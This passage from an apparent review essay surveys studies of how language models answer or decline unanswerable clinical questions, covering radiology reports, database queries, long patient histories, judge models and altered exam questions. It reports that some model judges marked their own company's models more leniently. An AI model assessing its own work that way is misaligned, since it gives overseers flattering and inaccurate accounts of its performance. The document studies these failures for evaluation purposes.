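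Whether the example is worth including depends on how much harm each error does. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it lowered scores on answerable questions by a total of about 156 points across all 13 models and prevented 55 false answers. It is therefore worthwhile only if a false answer does at least 2.8 times as much harm as withholding a perfect answer. This ratio is about 1.4 for Scout alone and about 5 for the other twelve models together. I suspect many clinicians would accept even a ratio of 5 for an invented drug dose, though perhaps not for a question whose answer they could find in the report in ten seconds.

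The study tested only one unanswerable example, and its explanation did not point out the confusion between a gallbladder stone and a bile duct stone. The example was always third and last in the prompt, so the study cannot separate the effect of an unanswerable example from that of a longer prompt. An example with a better explanation, or one about a topic that the report never mentions, might work better or worse.

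The effect of the two answerable examples is less clear because it depends on the measure. When answers were scored by shared words, most of the small gain came from the answerability shift. Sinha and McDonald also used RadGraph F1, which compares clinical findings and the relations between them, and by that measure most of the gain came from better extraction. Both measures led to the same conclusion about the unanswerable example.

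### Letting other models vote

Sinha and McDonald tested a consensus gate that combines the models' decisions about whether to answer. It keeps a model's answer only if at least *t* of the other 12 models also answered the question, and otherwise replaces the answer with an abstention. The gate never changes the text of an answer or turns an abstention into an answer, so it can only lower FAR and raise OAR.

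They chose *t* on half of the reports, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. With no examples in the prompt, the gate lowered average FAR by 0.040 (about six fewer false answers per model) and raised OAR by 0.010 (about five more over-abstentions), with no detectable change in F1. The unanswerable example had prevented about four false answers per model and added 17 over-abstentions, though relative to a different baseline.

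When they used one value of *t* for all models, the most common choice was 4. A gate that lenient removes only answers to questions that most of the other models declined, which probably explains why it did so little harm. DeepSeek V3.2 benefited most, with its FAR falling by 0.144, followed by Scout, Ministral and Maverick, all of them open models. The gate lowered average FAR by only 0.011 after the unanswerable example, when the models were already declining more.

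A hospital could not simply copy this gate, because it needs 13 model calls for every question and six of the voters are closed models, which many hospitals can't use on patient data. Sinha and McDonald did not report results for a gate of only open models, but they did test gates with a single partner model. Across all pairs, the median reduction in FAR was 0.049, but F1 fell by 0.013, because one partner is more likely than twelve to be wrong about a question that has an answer.

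Every result in this study is based on the yes-or-no flag in the models' output. On an unanswerable question, a model that set the flag to "unanswerable" and filled the rationale with repeated sentences would therefore score 1, as long as the software could read the output. If the software could not read it after three attempts, Sinha and McDonald counted the response as an abstention, which also scores 1 on an unanswerable question. This happened for only 3 of 31,928 predictions, but that count excludes unreadable outputs that were replaced on a second or third attempt.

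### Judging abstentions in free text

Chat replies have no flag that marks an abstention, so someone has to decide whether each reply is one. The simplest method is to search for phrases like "I'm sorry", but it makes obvious mistakes. In a medical example from *sudoLLM* (2025), the model says it is sorry to hear about the user's discomfort and then gives advice. Phrase matching would count that reply as a refusal.

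*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two automatic methods of detecting refusals with human labels, using responses to unsafe or seemingly unsafe requests. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels on 90.0% of responses, and a trained classifier agreed on 96.3%. Both figures exclude the roughly 11% of responses on which the human labelers disagreed with each other. In these responses, the model either asked for clarification or admitted a limitation and then offered partial help. A reply to an unanswerable clinical question could easily take either form.

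The measured abstention rate can depend more on the counting rule than on the model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that, for one open model, a grader that interpreted the replies counted 20% of them as abstentions, while a rule that accepted only explicit declarations counted 1%.

Most researchers now give the task to a second language model, which they call a judge. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, used Llama 3.1 8B to judge responses to more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The judge receives the question, the response and a long set of instructions, and replies "Yes" or "No". The instructions suit general questions better than clinical records. They treat an answer with enough caveats as an abstention, so "The creatinine is probably about 1.1, but I can't be certain" might count as one, although the number is invented. They also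 include the rule that the "verbosity of the answer does not matter", so in the constructed ultrasound case the judge would probably put the clean abstention, the one that digresses into kidney lengths and the one that loops in the same category. The judge also sees a label that states whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. Seeing the label could bias its verdicts towards the expected answer.

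Kirichenko and colleagues used half of a set of 300 responses to refine the judge, then checked judges against human labels on the other half. Llama 3.1 8B was right 88% of the time. It found 83% of the true abstentions, and 86% of the responses it labeled as abstentions were true abstentions. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time but found only 77% of the abstentions. Errors of this size can badly distort a low FAR. If Llama had the same error rates when judging a model that truly abstained on 90% of unanswerable questions, the measured abstention rate would be about 76%, and a FAR of 10% would be measured as 24%.

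The judge in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) made two kinds of mistake that are particularly relevant to clinical questions. It sometimes labelled direct answers as abstentions, and it missed some replies that rejected a false premise with a bare negation. For the constructed report, "There is no stone" is such a reply, and it is the correct response to a question about the size of a stone. The judge still labelled 44% of responses as abstentions, close to the human annotators' 46%. Because these mistakes offset each other, the overall rate can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong.

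Judges do better with a narrower question. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians reviewed 79 answers to questions about health records, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with their majority on 96.2% of them. It agreed less often about which errors were hallucinations. To identify a hallucination, a reviewer has to know whether the model invented a fact or misused a real one, which is hard to tell from an incomplete excerpt of the record.

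High agreement with clinicians does not show that a judge can detect errors. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, illustrate this with 100 constructed clinical notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that passes every note agrees with the clinicians on 95 and catches none of the unsafe ones. Such a judge would also show high agreement when assessing a clinical model that rarely gave false answers. They therefore ask researchers to report the full table of hits, misses and false alarms, and to set thresholds in advance. They also cite an audit of three commercial note-writing systems in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

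Physicians are also an imperfect standard for marking answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short answers to medical exam questions. Agreement between pairs of physicians averaged 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the physicians' consensus, while individual physicians reached 0.71 against the consensus of the others. But four of the five models that marked their own answers did so more generously than judges from other model families.

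### How the choice of judge changes a result

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) shows how much this generosity can matter. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. Four closed models replied, and a judge decided whether each reply acknowledged the gap or gave a confident answer as if nothing were missing. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it had the second-lowest rate of confident answers, at 14%. When the three judges from other companies marked the same replies, its rate was 30%, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse.

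GPT-5.5 judged every model leniently, which explains part of the gap. After adjusting for that, it still favoured its own replies by about 10 percentage points, though with 50 conversations this could be chance. Taken together, the four judges showed a statistically significant preference for their own companies' models. The ranking stayed the same when Afrasyab removed any one judge from the panel. The fairly narrow practical lesson is that a model should not be the sole judge of itself.

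The judges were also more lenient than clinicians, and using a panel did not fix this. On a sample of 50 replies, the four judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges approved. The test was rough, since 24 of the 33 different prompts behind the sample broke off in the middle of a word and 14 could still be answered. The prompts were also conversations with no record to check against, so the figures don't carry over directly to questions about a radiology report.

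Judges can also be too strict. A second study, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), measured how much a cautious prompt reduced overconfident answers. The reduction was 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano judged the answers and 13.1 when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same ones. Of 3,534 responses, GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 rated safe, and only 15 were the reverse. Two physicians reviewed 46 of these disputed responses and agreed with the more lenient judge every time. Because judges were too lenient in one study and too strict in the other, no standard correction would fix both.

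Afrasyab had to discard a third physician's labels for that review because the physician had called 88% of the responses unsafe, compared with 6% in an earlier batch, and had given almost identical written reasons for most of them. The two clinicians in the missing-information study may have disagreed for a different reason. Afrasyab suggests that one may have wanted the model to ask for the missing details before giving any advice, while the other accepted conditional advice that stated the uncertainty. Both standards are defensible, and a hospital would have to choose one before it could count a model's false answers in free text.

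## Answers the record does not support

The models that Sinha and McDonald tested on RadQA answered between 12% and 26% of the unanswerable questions. All false answers count equally in those rates, whether the model copied the wrong line of a report or made up a laboratory value. The difference matters to clinicians because it largely determines whether they can spot the error from the answer alone or have to open the record.

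| Where the content comes from | Example | Could a clinician detect it without opening the record? |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant passage of the record | Asked for the creatinine, the model replies "1.4", which is the width of the kidney cyst in centimetres | Not from the number alone, but easily if the model quotes the phrase "Simple cyst, 1.4 cm" |
| Real data under the wrong label | Asked for invoice numbers, the model lists identifiers from another column of the billing table | Rarely, unless the software shows the query and the clinician can read it |
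| General medical knowledge | Asked about the side effects of propofol, an anaesthetic, the model lists the usual ones | Usually, because nothing in the answer is specific to a patient |
| No source at all | Asked for the creatinine, the model replies "1.1 mg/dL, within the normal range" | No, because the value is an ordinary one |

General knowledge and fabrication both draw on what the model learned in training. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the sentence is about medicine or about this patient. "Propofol can lower blood pressure" is general knowledge, which a clinician can judge from their own training. "The patient's blood pressure fell after propofol" is a claim about an event, and the model has fabricated it if the record doesn't mention that event.

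Clinicians' own knowledge helps them catch an unsupported answer that is odd, but helps much less when the answer is typical, and language models tend to write typical answers. Most doctors would check a creatinine of 11 against the laboratory system, but not one of 1.1.

### Real data under the wrong label

An answer drawn from a database can be false even when every value in it is genuine. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets researchers question MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records, in plain English. The language model inspects the tables, writes a SQL query, runs it and reports the result. To test reliability, the team ran gpt-oss-20B on a laptop with 32 GB of memory and gave it 100 of the 233 unanswerable questions from the 2024 EHRSQL competition. At least two people, one with technical and one with clinical expertise, reviewed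 each response.

The model abstained on 69 of the 100 questions (95% confidence interval 59.4 to 77.2). It answered 12 with mismatched data from the database and 15 from general knowledge. On the other four, it asked for clarification or misinterpreted the question. The false-answer rate is therefore at least 27%, and 31% if those four all count as false answers.

Al Attrach and colleagues also gave the model 100 answerable questions, and it got 93 right, compared with 94 for the closed model Claude Sonnet 4. A hospital that tested only answerable questions would have concluded that the small open model was about as good as the large closed one. We don't know if that holds for unanswerable questions, because the study did not test Claude on them.

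On RadQA the same open model had a false-answer rate of only 16%. The questions and the software differed too much for a direct comparison, but Sinha and McDonald's yes-or-no flag may have helped, because it forces the model to make a decision, which a free conversation with a database does not.

The invoice question shows how a mismatched answer comes about. The user asked for "the invoice numbers of the female patients who are not deceased", and the database has no invoice numbers. The error can be traced through five steps:

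1. The model needs a column that corresponds to "invoice number", and none exists.
2. It settles on the nearest candidate, a column called event_id in the table of costs. An event_id is not an invoice number.
3. It writes a query that joins the costs to the patients, keeps the women with no recorded death, and renames event_id as an invoice number in the output.
4. The database runs the query without complaint, because SQL allows a query to give any column any name.
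5. The result comes back as a list of genuine identifiers under a heading that matches the question, and the model presents it as the answer.

A simplified version of such a query would be:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT cost.event_id AS invoice_number
FROM cost JOIN patients ON cost.subject_id = patients.subject_id
WHERE patients.gender = 'f' AND patients.dod IS NULL
```

The first line is wrong, but the rest is correct: the patients are women, the database records no date of death for them, and the identifiers belong to their costs.

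The other examples are similar. When asked about locations among hospitals, the model returned the categories of place from which patients were admitted, although all the data come from a single hospital. When asked for the "short title" of a diagnosis code, it returned the first few words of the long title, the only title in the database. That answer is partly invented because the database contains the words but doesn't specify where to cut them.

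Al Attrach and colleagues found the same behaviour on answerable questions. One question concerned patients with a diagnosis of a body mass index between 35.0 and 35.9. The model used the code for general obesity instead and explained that body mass index was not directly available. The database has a code for exactly that range, but the model failed to find it. The answer was wrong, but users could at least see from the explanation that the model had made a substitution, which they could not see from the relabelled event_id column.

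M3 keeps the query available next to the answer, so a reader who knows SQL could spot the renamed column. However, the system is meant for people who don't know SQL or the layout of the tables. Al Attrach and colleagues warn that such users may miss these errors because the results look well-formed, and suggest having the model check for ambiguity or ask a clarifying question before it writes the query.

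The 15 general-knowledge answers, such as summaries of propofol's side effects and recommendations for treating atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), seem less dangerous. Many may be medically sound, and someone who asks for a drug's side effects may want a general summary. The benchmark counts them as errors because the database does not contain the information. The main risk is that a reader mistakes a textbook list for a finding about this hospital's patients.

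### Invented values and unexplained "no"s

Models seem to invent answers more often when the context is text instead of a database. In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) used a language model to turn the MIMIC-IV records of 385 patients into doctor-patient conversations over several visits. They wrote 1,500 questions about laboratory results and medications that the conversations do not state, such as a patient's potassium on a particular date. Of the four models they tested, only DeepSeek-V3 is open.

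Of 307 examined responses that the scoring software had not recognised as abstentions, all from tests in which the models had the full conversation, 36% gave a made-up specific value and 28% were a bare "yes" or "no". The remaining 36% were mixed, but 93% of these were wordy abstentions that the software had missed, so about a third of the apparent false answers were correct refusals. Among the genuine false answers, about 54% were invented values and about 42% were bare yes-or-no replies.

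These shares pool all four models, so DeepSeek's own mix may be different. The contrast with M3 is still striking, probably because a database can return only values that it holds, while a model that answers from text writes the value itself and can write one that the text does not contain. When the model uses a database, its errors therefore tend to be labelling errors.

Yes-or-no answers are hard to classify because they have so little content to trace. If a user asks whether a patient was taking warfarin and the record never mentions the drug, the model may reply "No" because it treated the omission as evidence that the patient was not taking it, or because most patients do not take warfarin. The answer is the same in both cases, and a clinician can check it only against the record.

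Automated risk scores can likewise treat missing information as a finding. The HEART score for chest pain adds points for a raised troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage. If the note has no troponin result and the software assumes a normal one, it adds no points, and the patient may appear to be at lower risk than the evidence supports. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) criticises this convention in MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, because assuming normal values overstates how often a note alone is enough to compute a score safely. It recommends that benchmarks using this convention report how often the note determines the patient's risk category. Otherwise, a model can get full marks for an answer that the note does not support.

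Wang and colleagues also varied how much of the record the models received. DeepSeek-V3 gave false answers to 29.9% of the unanswerable questions when it had the full conversation, 11.7% when it had only the latest visit, and 64.5% when it had no record. The true rates are lower because some wordy abstentions were counted as answers. Pooled over the four models, the gap between the full conversation and the latest visit was 16 percentage points, or 9 under a more tolerant count.

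Cutting the record to one visit is not a practical remedy, however. DeepSeek-V3 correctly retrieved 81% of the requested laboratory values when it had the full conversation, and 16% when it had only the latest visit. It gave fewer false answers with the shorter record partly because it could no longer answer most of the real questions.

### Long patient histories

*MedLoCoMo* (2026) is the widest comparison of open models on this problem, and it also uses synthetic conversations based on MIMIC-IV. Each of its 100 patients has about 30 hospital admissions and a full history of about 75,000 tokens. A third of the questions are unanswerable because no admission supports them, but they are plausible for the patient, so many are likely to be near misses. Human reviewers checked about 300 question-answer pairs of all kinds and found no errors.

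The table shows false-answer rates, calculated from the published abstention rates, alongside the models' accuracy on answerable questions. It includes GPT-5.1, a closed model, for comparison.

| Model | False-answer rate | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | 9.8% | 64.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 35.4% | 25.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 47.0% | 33.9% |
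| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 59.5% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.2% | 58.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 90.2% | 22.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 99.3% | 18.6% |
| Lingshu-32B | 100% | 24.8% |
| MediPhi | 100% | 13.9% |

The best open model did slightly better than GPT-5.1 on the unanswerable questions, so being open does not in itself make a model worse at them. Results varied widely among the open models. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, from the same family, were about equally accurate on answerable questions, but the smaller model gave roughly eight times as many false answers to unanswerable ones. As on RadQA, testing the models only on answerable questions would not have shown which one to trust when the answer is missing.

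Medical training did not reliably help. MedGemma-27B, the medical version of Gemma3-27B, gave fewer false answers than its parent but was also less accurate on answerable questions. The scoring recognised no abstentions from two other medical models, Lingshu-32B and MediPhi, which gave them a false-answer rate of exactly 100%. That rate is somewhat suspicious over thousands of questions. The scoring accepted various phrasings of an abstention, but Wang and colleagues' experience shows that such rules can still miss many refusals.

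Gemma3-12B gave false answers to 90% of the unanswerable questions about a single admission but to only 29% of those that spanned several admissions. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two rates were identical. An overall rate can therefore hide a type of question that a model almost never declines to answer.

Instead of giving a model a patient's whole history, hospitals often use retrieval, in which software searches the record for passages that resemble the question and supplies only those. This could plausibly make false answers more common, because the search is designed to return similar passages even when none contains the answer. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, tested this on four small open models with 286 of MedLoCoMo's unanswerable questions. A correct response had to reject the unsupported premise or say that the record did not contain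 the answer.

| What the model received | Correct responses, unanswerable questions | Correct responses, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, as far as it fitted | 14.8% | 44.8% |
| Most recent admissions | 30.7% | 44.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 28.7% | 61.9% |
| Retrieved facts, extracted beforehand by another model | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Retrieved passages and facts | 30.9% | 63.1% |

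Retrieval improved the models' results on both kinds of question, but even in the best condition they failed on two-thirds of the unanswerable ones. The averages also overstate the improvement because they include Mistral-7B. Given retrieved facts, it answered 62.2% of the unanswerable questions correctly, far more than the other models. With the full history, however, it produced a valid output for only 179 of 1,000 questions of all kinds, and Akinrele and colleagues counted every failed output as wrong. Without Mistral-7B, the average for the other three models rises from 14.0% with the full history to 23.9% with retrieved facts and 25.4% with passages and facts together.

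Qwen3-8B had the most extreme result. When it received retrieved facts, it correctly rejected none of the 143 unanswerable questions that spanned several admissions. In the same condition, it answered 53.8% of answerable questions correctly.

The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model judged the responses and no clinician checked its judgments. A second judge agreed with the first on 78.7% of responses to answerable and unanswerable questions combined. Errors on the scale of that disagreement could change the averages considerably, but the models are still unlikely to abstain reliably.

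Retrieval can also make answerable questions unanswerable. When Wang and colleagues' search fetched five visits per question, it missed the relevant visit for about 7% of the questions that had one. If the model then says that the patient never had a test, a clinician cannot tell from the answer whether the record lacks the result or the search missed it.

### Errors when the answer is there

Two further studies of open models report high error rates, but mostly on questions that the supplied text does answer. These rates provide a baseline for how often a model errs when the text contains the answer, so they are not false-answer rates.

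The first study, *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026), collected the errors of BioMistral-7B, an open medical model, to use as examples in prompts for other models. The researchers asked BioMistral-7B 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the references and marked 348 (36.2%) as wrong. On a sample of 100, GPT-4o's marking agreed with the majority of three medical students 94% of the time.

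One wrong answer concerned a stress fracture near the top of a patient's thigh bone. BioMistral was asked what had caused the fracture and how doctors had managed it. According to the reference answer, the cause was a drug, apparently the osteoporosis medicine Fosamax, and the treatment was a total hip replacement. BioMistral answered that the patient had fallen from standing height while squatting and that surgeons had repaired the bone with a nail. A human reviewer judged that the model had invented both the fall and the operation.

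A specialist might have doubted the fall, because stress fractures usually come from repeated strain or weakened bone. The operation would have been much harder to doubt, because a nail is a common treatment for a fracture there. The invented treatment was more typical than the real one, so a specialist relying on medical knowledge alone would have favoured the wrong answer.

GPT-4o also marked the answer as wrong, but for reasons that had little to do with the record. Its explanation corrected the spelling of the drug and discussed how surgeons typically treat such fractures. It did not point out that the model had invented a fall. This is a reason for caution about the next set of figures, because GPT-4o also sorted the 348 errors into types, and one answer could have several:

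| Type of error | Wrong answers with this label |
|---|---|
| Factual error | 341 (98.0%) |
| Incomplete reasoning | 286 (82.2%) |
| Fabricated source | 18 (5.2%) |

Liao and colleagues conclude that most errors came from failing to combine evidence in the record, and few from inventing unsupported facts. The table only weakly supports this. The label "factual error" applies to nearly every wrong answer, so it is little help in identifying where the content came from. "Fabricated source" may also be too narrow to cover every invented detail about a patient. The share of wrong answers that contain invention could be well above 5%.

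In another case the model drew the wrong conclusion from correct figures. It reported that a patient's haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, had gone from 9.0 to 11.6, but said that it had not improved. A clinician could catch that mistake without opening the record, because the answer contradicts itself.

BioMistral's accuracy fell from 74.1% when a question came with one discharge summary to 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. More text makes the right passage harder to find, but BioMistral's context window also holds only about 4,000 tokens, and long summaries can fill most of it. If part of a record did not fit, some questions counted as answerable could not be answered from the text the model received. The published results do not report those questions separately.

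Newer general models of similar size did much better on the same questions. Qwen3-8B answered 92.4% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 89.1%, before any correction for the judge's errors. But Akinrele and colleagues used different material, and there Qwen3-8B correctly handled only 16.8% of the unanswerable questions when it had the full history.

*Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) provides the other baseline. LLaMA-70B-Instruct received paragraphs from medical textbooks and wrote a question and an answer from each. Medically trained annotators then compared the results with the paragraphs. They found hallucinations in 1,090 of 5,543 answers (19.7%, 95% confidence interval 18.6 to 20.7), even though the model always had the source passage in its context.

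Almost all of the material (98.8%) received the highest mark for what the study calls plausibility, which measured how relevant an item was to general medical practice. Colelough and colleagues infer that a non-expert would seldom notice the errors. That is believable, but the mark does not show that the annotators found the false answers convincing.

The 19.7% also covers more than unsupported statements, because the study's definition of hallucination includes inaccurate and irrelevant content and failures to follow instructions. Annotators raised 1,102 flags, and 656 of them concerned list and multiple-choice questions, for which the software sometimes added wrong options to make the question harder. The other formats had about 12 flags per 100 items, which is probably the better baseline for a doctor who asks a plain question about a text that contains the answer.

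## Tests in which the right option has been removed

Some researchers test abstention without a patient record. They take multiple-choice questions from medical exams, replace the correct option with one such as "insufficient information", and count how often a model chooses the replacement. Each response is a single letter that software can mark, so these tests need no judge and can easily cover many models.

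Suppose the question is "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?" and the options are vitamins A, B12, C and D. A researcher deletes vitamin C and adds "insufficient information". As with the creatinine question about the ultrasound report, the model faces several plausible wrong answers and has a safe way to decline. But the scurvy question gives enough information to answer it, and the model probably knows that the answer is vitamin C. "Insufficient information" is therefore false, so a well-informed model has no true option to choose. The creatinine question is different because nobody could work out a creatinine value from an ultrasound report.

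The test also gives the model no document to search, and a model that can only pick a letter can't invent a laboratory value or ramble. Failure therefore shows that a model tends to choose from a list when every option is wrong, but not whether it would make up a creatinine value.

Better wording of the answer options removes part of the problem. In the multiple-choice part of the missing-information study, Afrasyab used "None of the other answers is correct" for questions whose right option had been removed, and "There is not enough information to answer this question" only where the context was missing.

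### Five models on 500 exam questions

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) used the less suitable wording "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They drew 500 questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams, and placed the new option at random among the three remaining wrong ones. Each model also had to state its confidence from 0 to 1.

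| Model | Correct, intact questions | Abstained, right option removed | Mean stated confidence, right option removed | Mean token probability, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 78.4% | 38.2% | 0.863 | 0.883 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 70.6% | 36.8% | 0.871 | 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B (open) | 49.8% | 23.8% | 0.998 | 0.657 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.691 | not available |
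| LLaMA-3-8B (open) | 75.0% | 15.6% | 0.970 | 0.280 |

A model picking at random among four options would abstain 25% of the time. Mistral was close to that rate, and GPT-5 and LLaMA were below it. The paper's conclusion that closed models abstain more is true only of the two GPT-4o models. GPT-5, also a closed model, falls between the two open models, and its difference from either was not statistically significant.

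GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the intact questions, so it may often have known the missing answer and rejected "insufficient information" as false. The study can't test this explanation. The intact questions had no abstention option, so the study also has no over-abstention rate and can't show whether GPT-4o recognised that the right answers were missing or was simply more inclined to abstain.

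In a separate experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the options unchanged and added warnings to the question. In the strongest warning, they wrote that the information might be insufficient and asked for caution. Accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 0.909 to 0.895 and Mistral's from 0.987 to 0.971. They count this as a failure to register uncertainty, which seems harsh because the question still contained all the clinical details and the warning was misleading.

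All five models are now old. The newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. The two open models ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits, which may have affected their answers.

### Stated confidence against token probability

The table's last two columns give two different measures of confidence. Stated confidence is a number that the model writes in its response. Token probability is the model's probability for the letter it chose. The researchers calculated this probability from the scores of the four option letters alone.

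For the open models, the two measures differed widely. LLaMA's stated confidence averaged 0.970 and its token probability 0.280. With four options, the most probable letter must have a probability of at least 0.25, so an average of 0.280 shows that LLaMA gave the letters nearly equal probabilities. Mistral's averages were 0.998 and 0.657. GPT-4o's two measures were nearly equal but uninformative. Both were above 0.86, although the model chose the only acceptable option 38.2% of the time.

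A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

On the intact questions, expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect, was 0.040 for GPT-5, 0.171 for LLaMA and 0.489 for Mistral. With the right options removed, it rose to 0.600, 0.814 and 0.760, respectively. GPT-5's good calibration on ordinary exam questions did not carry over to the altered ones.

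GPT-5's stated confidence still had some use. The model chose a wrong option on 80.8% of the questions, but did so with high confidence (roughly 0.8 or more) on only 18.6% of them. Hiding answers below that level would have stopped about three-quarters of the wrong ones. It would probably also have hidden many right answers to intact questions, where GPT-5's confidence averaged only 0.81. The same rule would have stopped almost none of Mistral's wrong answers.

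The LLaMA figures need particular caution because they are inconsistent. The paper defines every response as either an abstention or a hallucination, so the two rates should add up to 1. LLaMA's abstention rate is 0.156 and its hallucination rate is 0.798, which leaves 23 of the 500 questions unaccounted for. Its rate of confident hallucinations, 0.828, is also higher than its overall hallucination rate, which is impossible. Both problems disappear if the true hallucination rate is 0.844, and unreadable responses might explain the missing 23. The paper also gives LLaMA's mean stated confidence as 0.970 in one table and 0.963 in another.

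The token probability of 0.280 is also suspiciously low for a model that got 75% of the intact questions right. The software may have read the scores at the wrong position or for the wrong version of each letter. A replication should check this before anyone concludes that LLaMA was close to guessing at random despite its stated confidence.

### Harder cases and different ways to decline

The largest of these studies, *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 open models (1 to 72 billion parameters) and two closed ones. It replaced the right option with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Besides MedMCQA, it used MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and Clinical Challenges from the medical journal JAMA, which describe real patients and ask what to do next. Each open model answered 1,200 questions from each source, and each closed model 400.

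The table shows results for the JAMA cases with three wrong options. The models had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Correct, right option present | Chose "None of the Above", right option removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.0% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.3% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% |
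| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 69.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 78.5% | 50.7% |

"None of the Above" is true in this test, so the scurvy problem can't explain the low rates. Ignorance can't explain all such failures either. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) warned models that there might be no valid option and set a one-point penalty for choosing an invalid one. The models still chose an invalid option on 9.9% to 52.2% of questions, and the problem persisted on questions they had reliably solved when the right option was included.

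Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two columns the "humility deficit" and conclude that it grows with model size. It does in the Llama and Gemma families, but in the Qwen3 family it was between 23 and 26 points at every size from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The measure also makes weak models look better than they are. Llama 3.2 1B had almost no deficit because it scored about 24% in both columns, roughly what guessing would produce. In Guo and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 had the highest abstention rate on the JAMA cases and one of the highest on the other two sets, although they write that it had the lowest of all the models.

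Models abstained less as the number of wrong options increased. On the JAMA cases, the average abstention rate fell from 55.8% with one wrong option to 36.8% with two and 26.0% with three. Random picking would have given 50%, 33% and 25%, so most of the fall can be explained by the larger number of options alone.

The wording of the abstention had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in about half of the JAMA cases, "I don't know" in 25% and "I need assistance" in 20%. Guo and colleagues suggest that models avoid options that give them less authority. A simpler explanation may be that the options mean different things. If a model has worked out the missing answer, "None of the Above" is still true but "I don't know" is not. For questions about records, "The report does not say" is closer to "None of the Above", because it is a claim about the text rather than the model.

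When both "None of the Above" and "I don't know" were available, models chose "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases on average, depending on the question set. They chose a wrong option in 52% to 71%.

Writing out reasoning before the answer raised the average rate at which models chose "None of the Above" by 2.4 to 8.5 points, but the effect on individual models varied widely. On questions with three wrong options, it raised Llama 3.1 70B's rate by 22.8 points on MedMCQA and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 25.2 points on MedQA.

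Abstention rates for small open models may not carry over from one set-up to another. On MedMCQA questions with three wrong options, GPT-4o abstained at similar rates in two studies, 40.2% in Guo and colleagues' and 38.2% in Tahermazandarani and colleagues'. But Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 48.2% in the first study, while its predecessor, LLaMA-3-8B, abstained on 15.6% in the second. The studies used different prompts, abstention wording, temperatures, compression and model versions, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

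### Whether models abstain on the right questions

To check whether a model abstains selectively, researchers must offer the same abstention option on questions it should answer and questions it should decline. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on MedQA and on questions from AMBOSS, a commercial study platform. They kept the correct option and added an "Abstain" option, then had GPT-4.1-mini identify the most informative fact in each question and rewrite the question without it.

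This is closer to a record with a gap, because the missing information is about the patient. The table shows how often some of the open models abstained on 705 MedQA questions when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and contained no examples.

| Model | Abstained, question intact | Abstained, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.2% | 11.3% |
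| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.6% | 1.0% |

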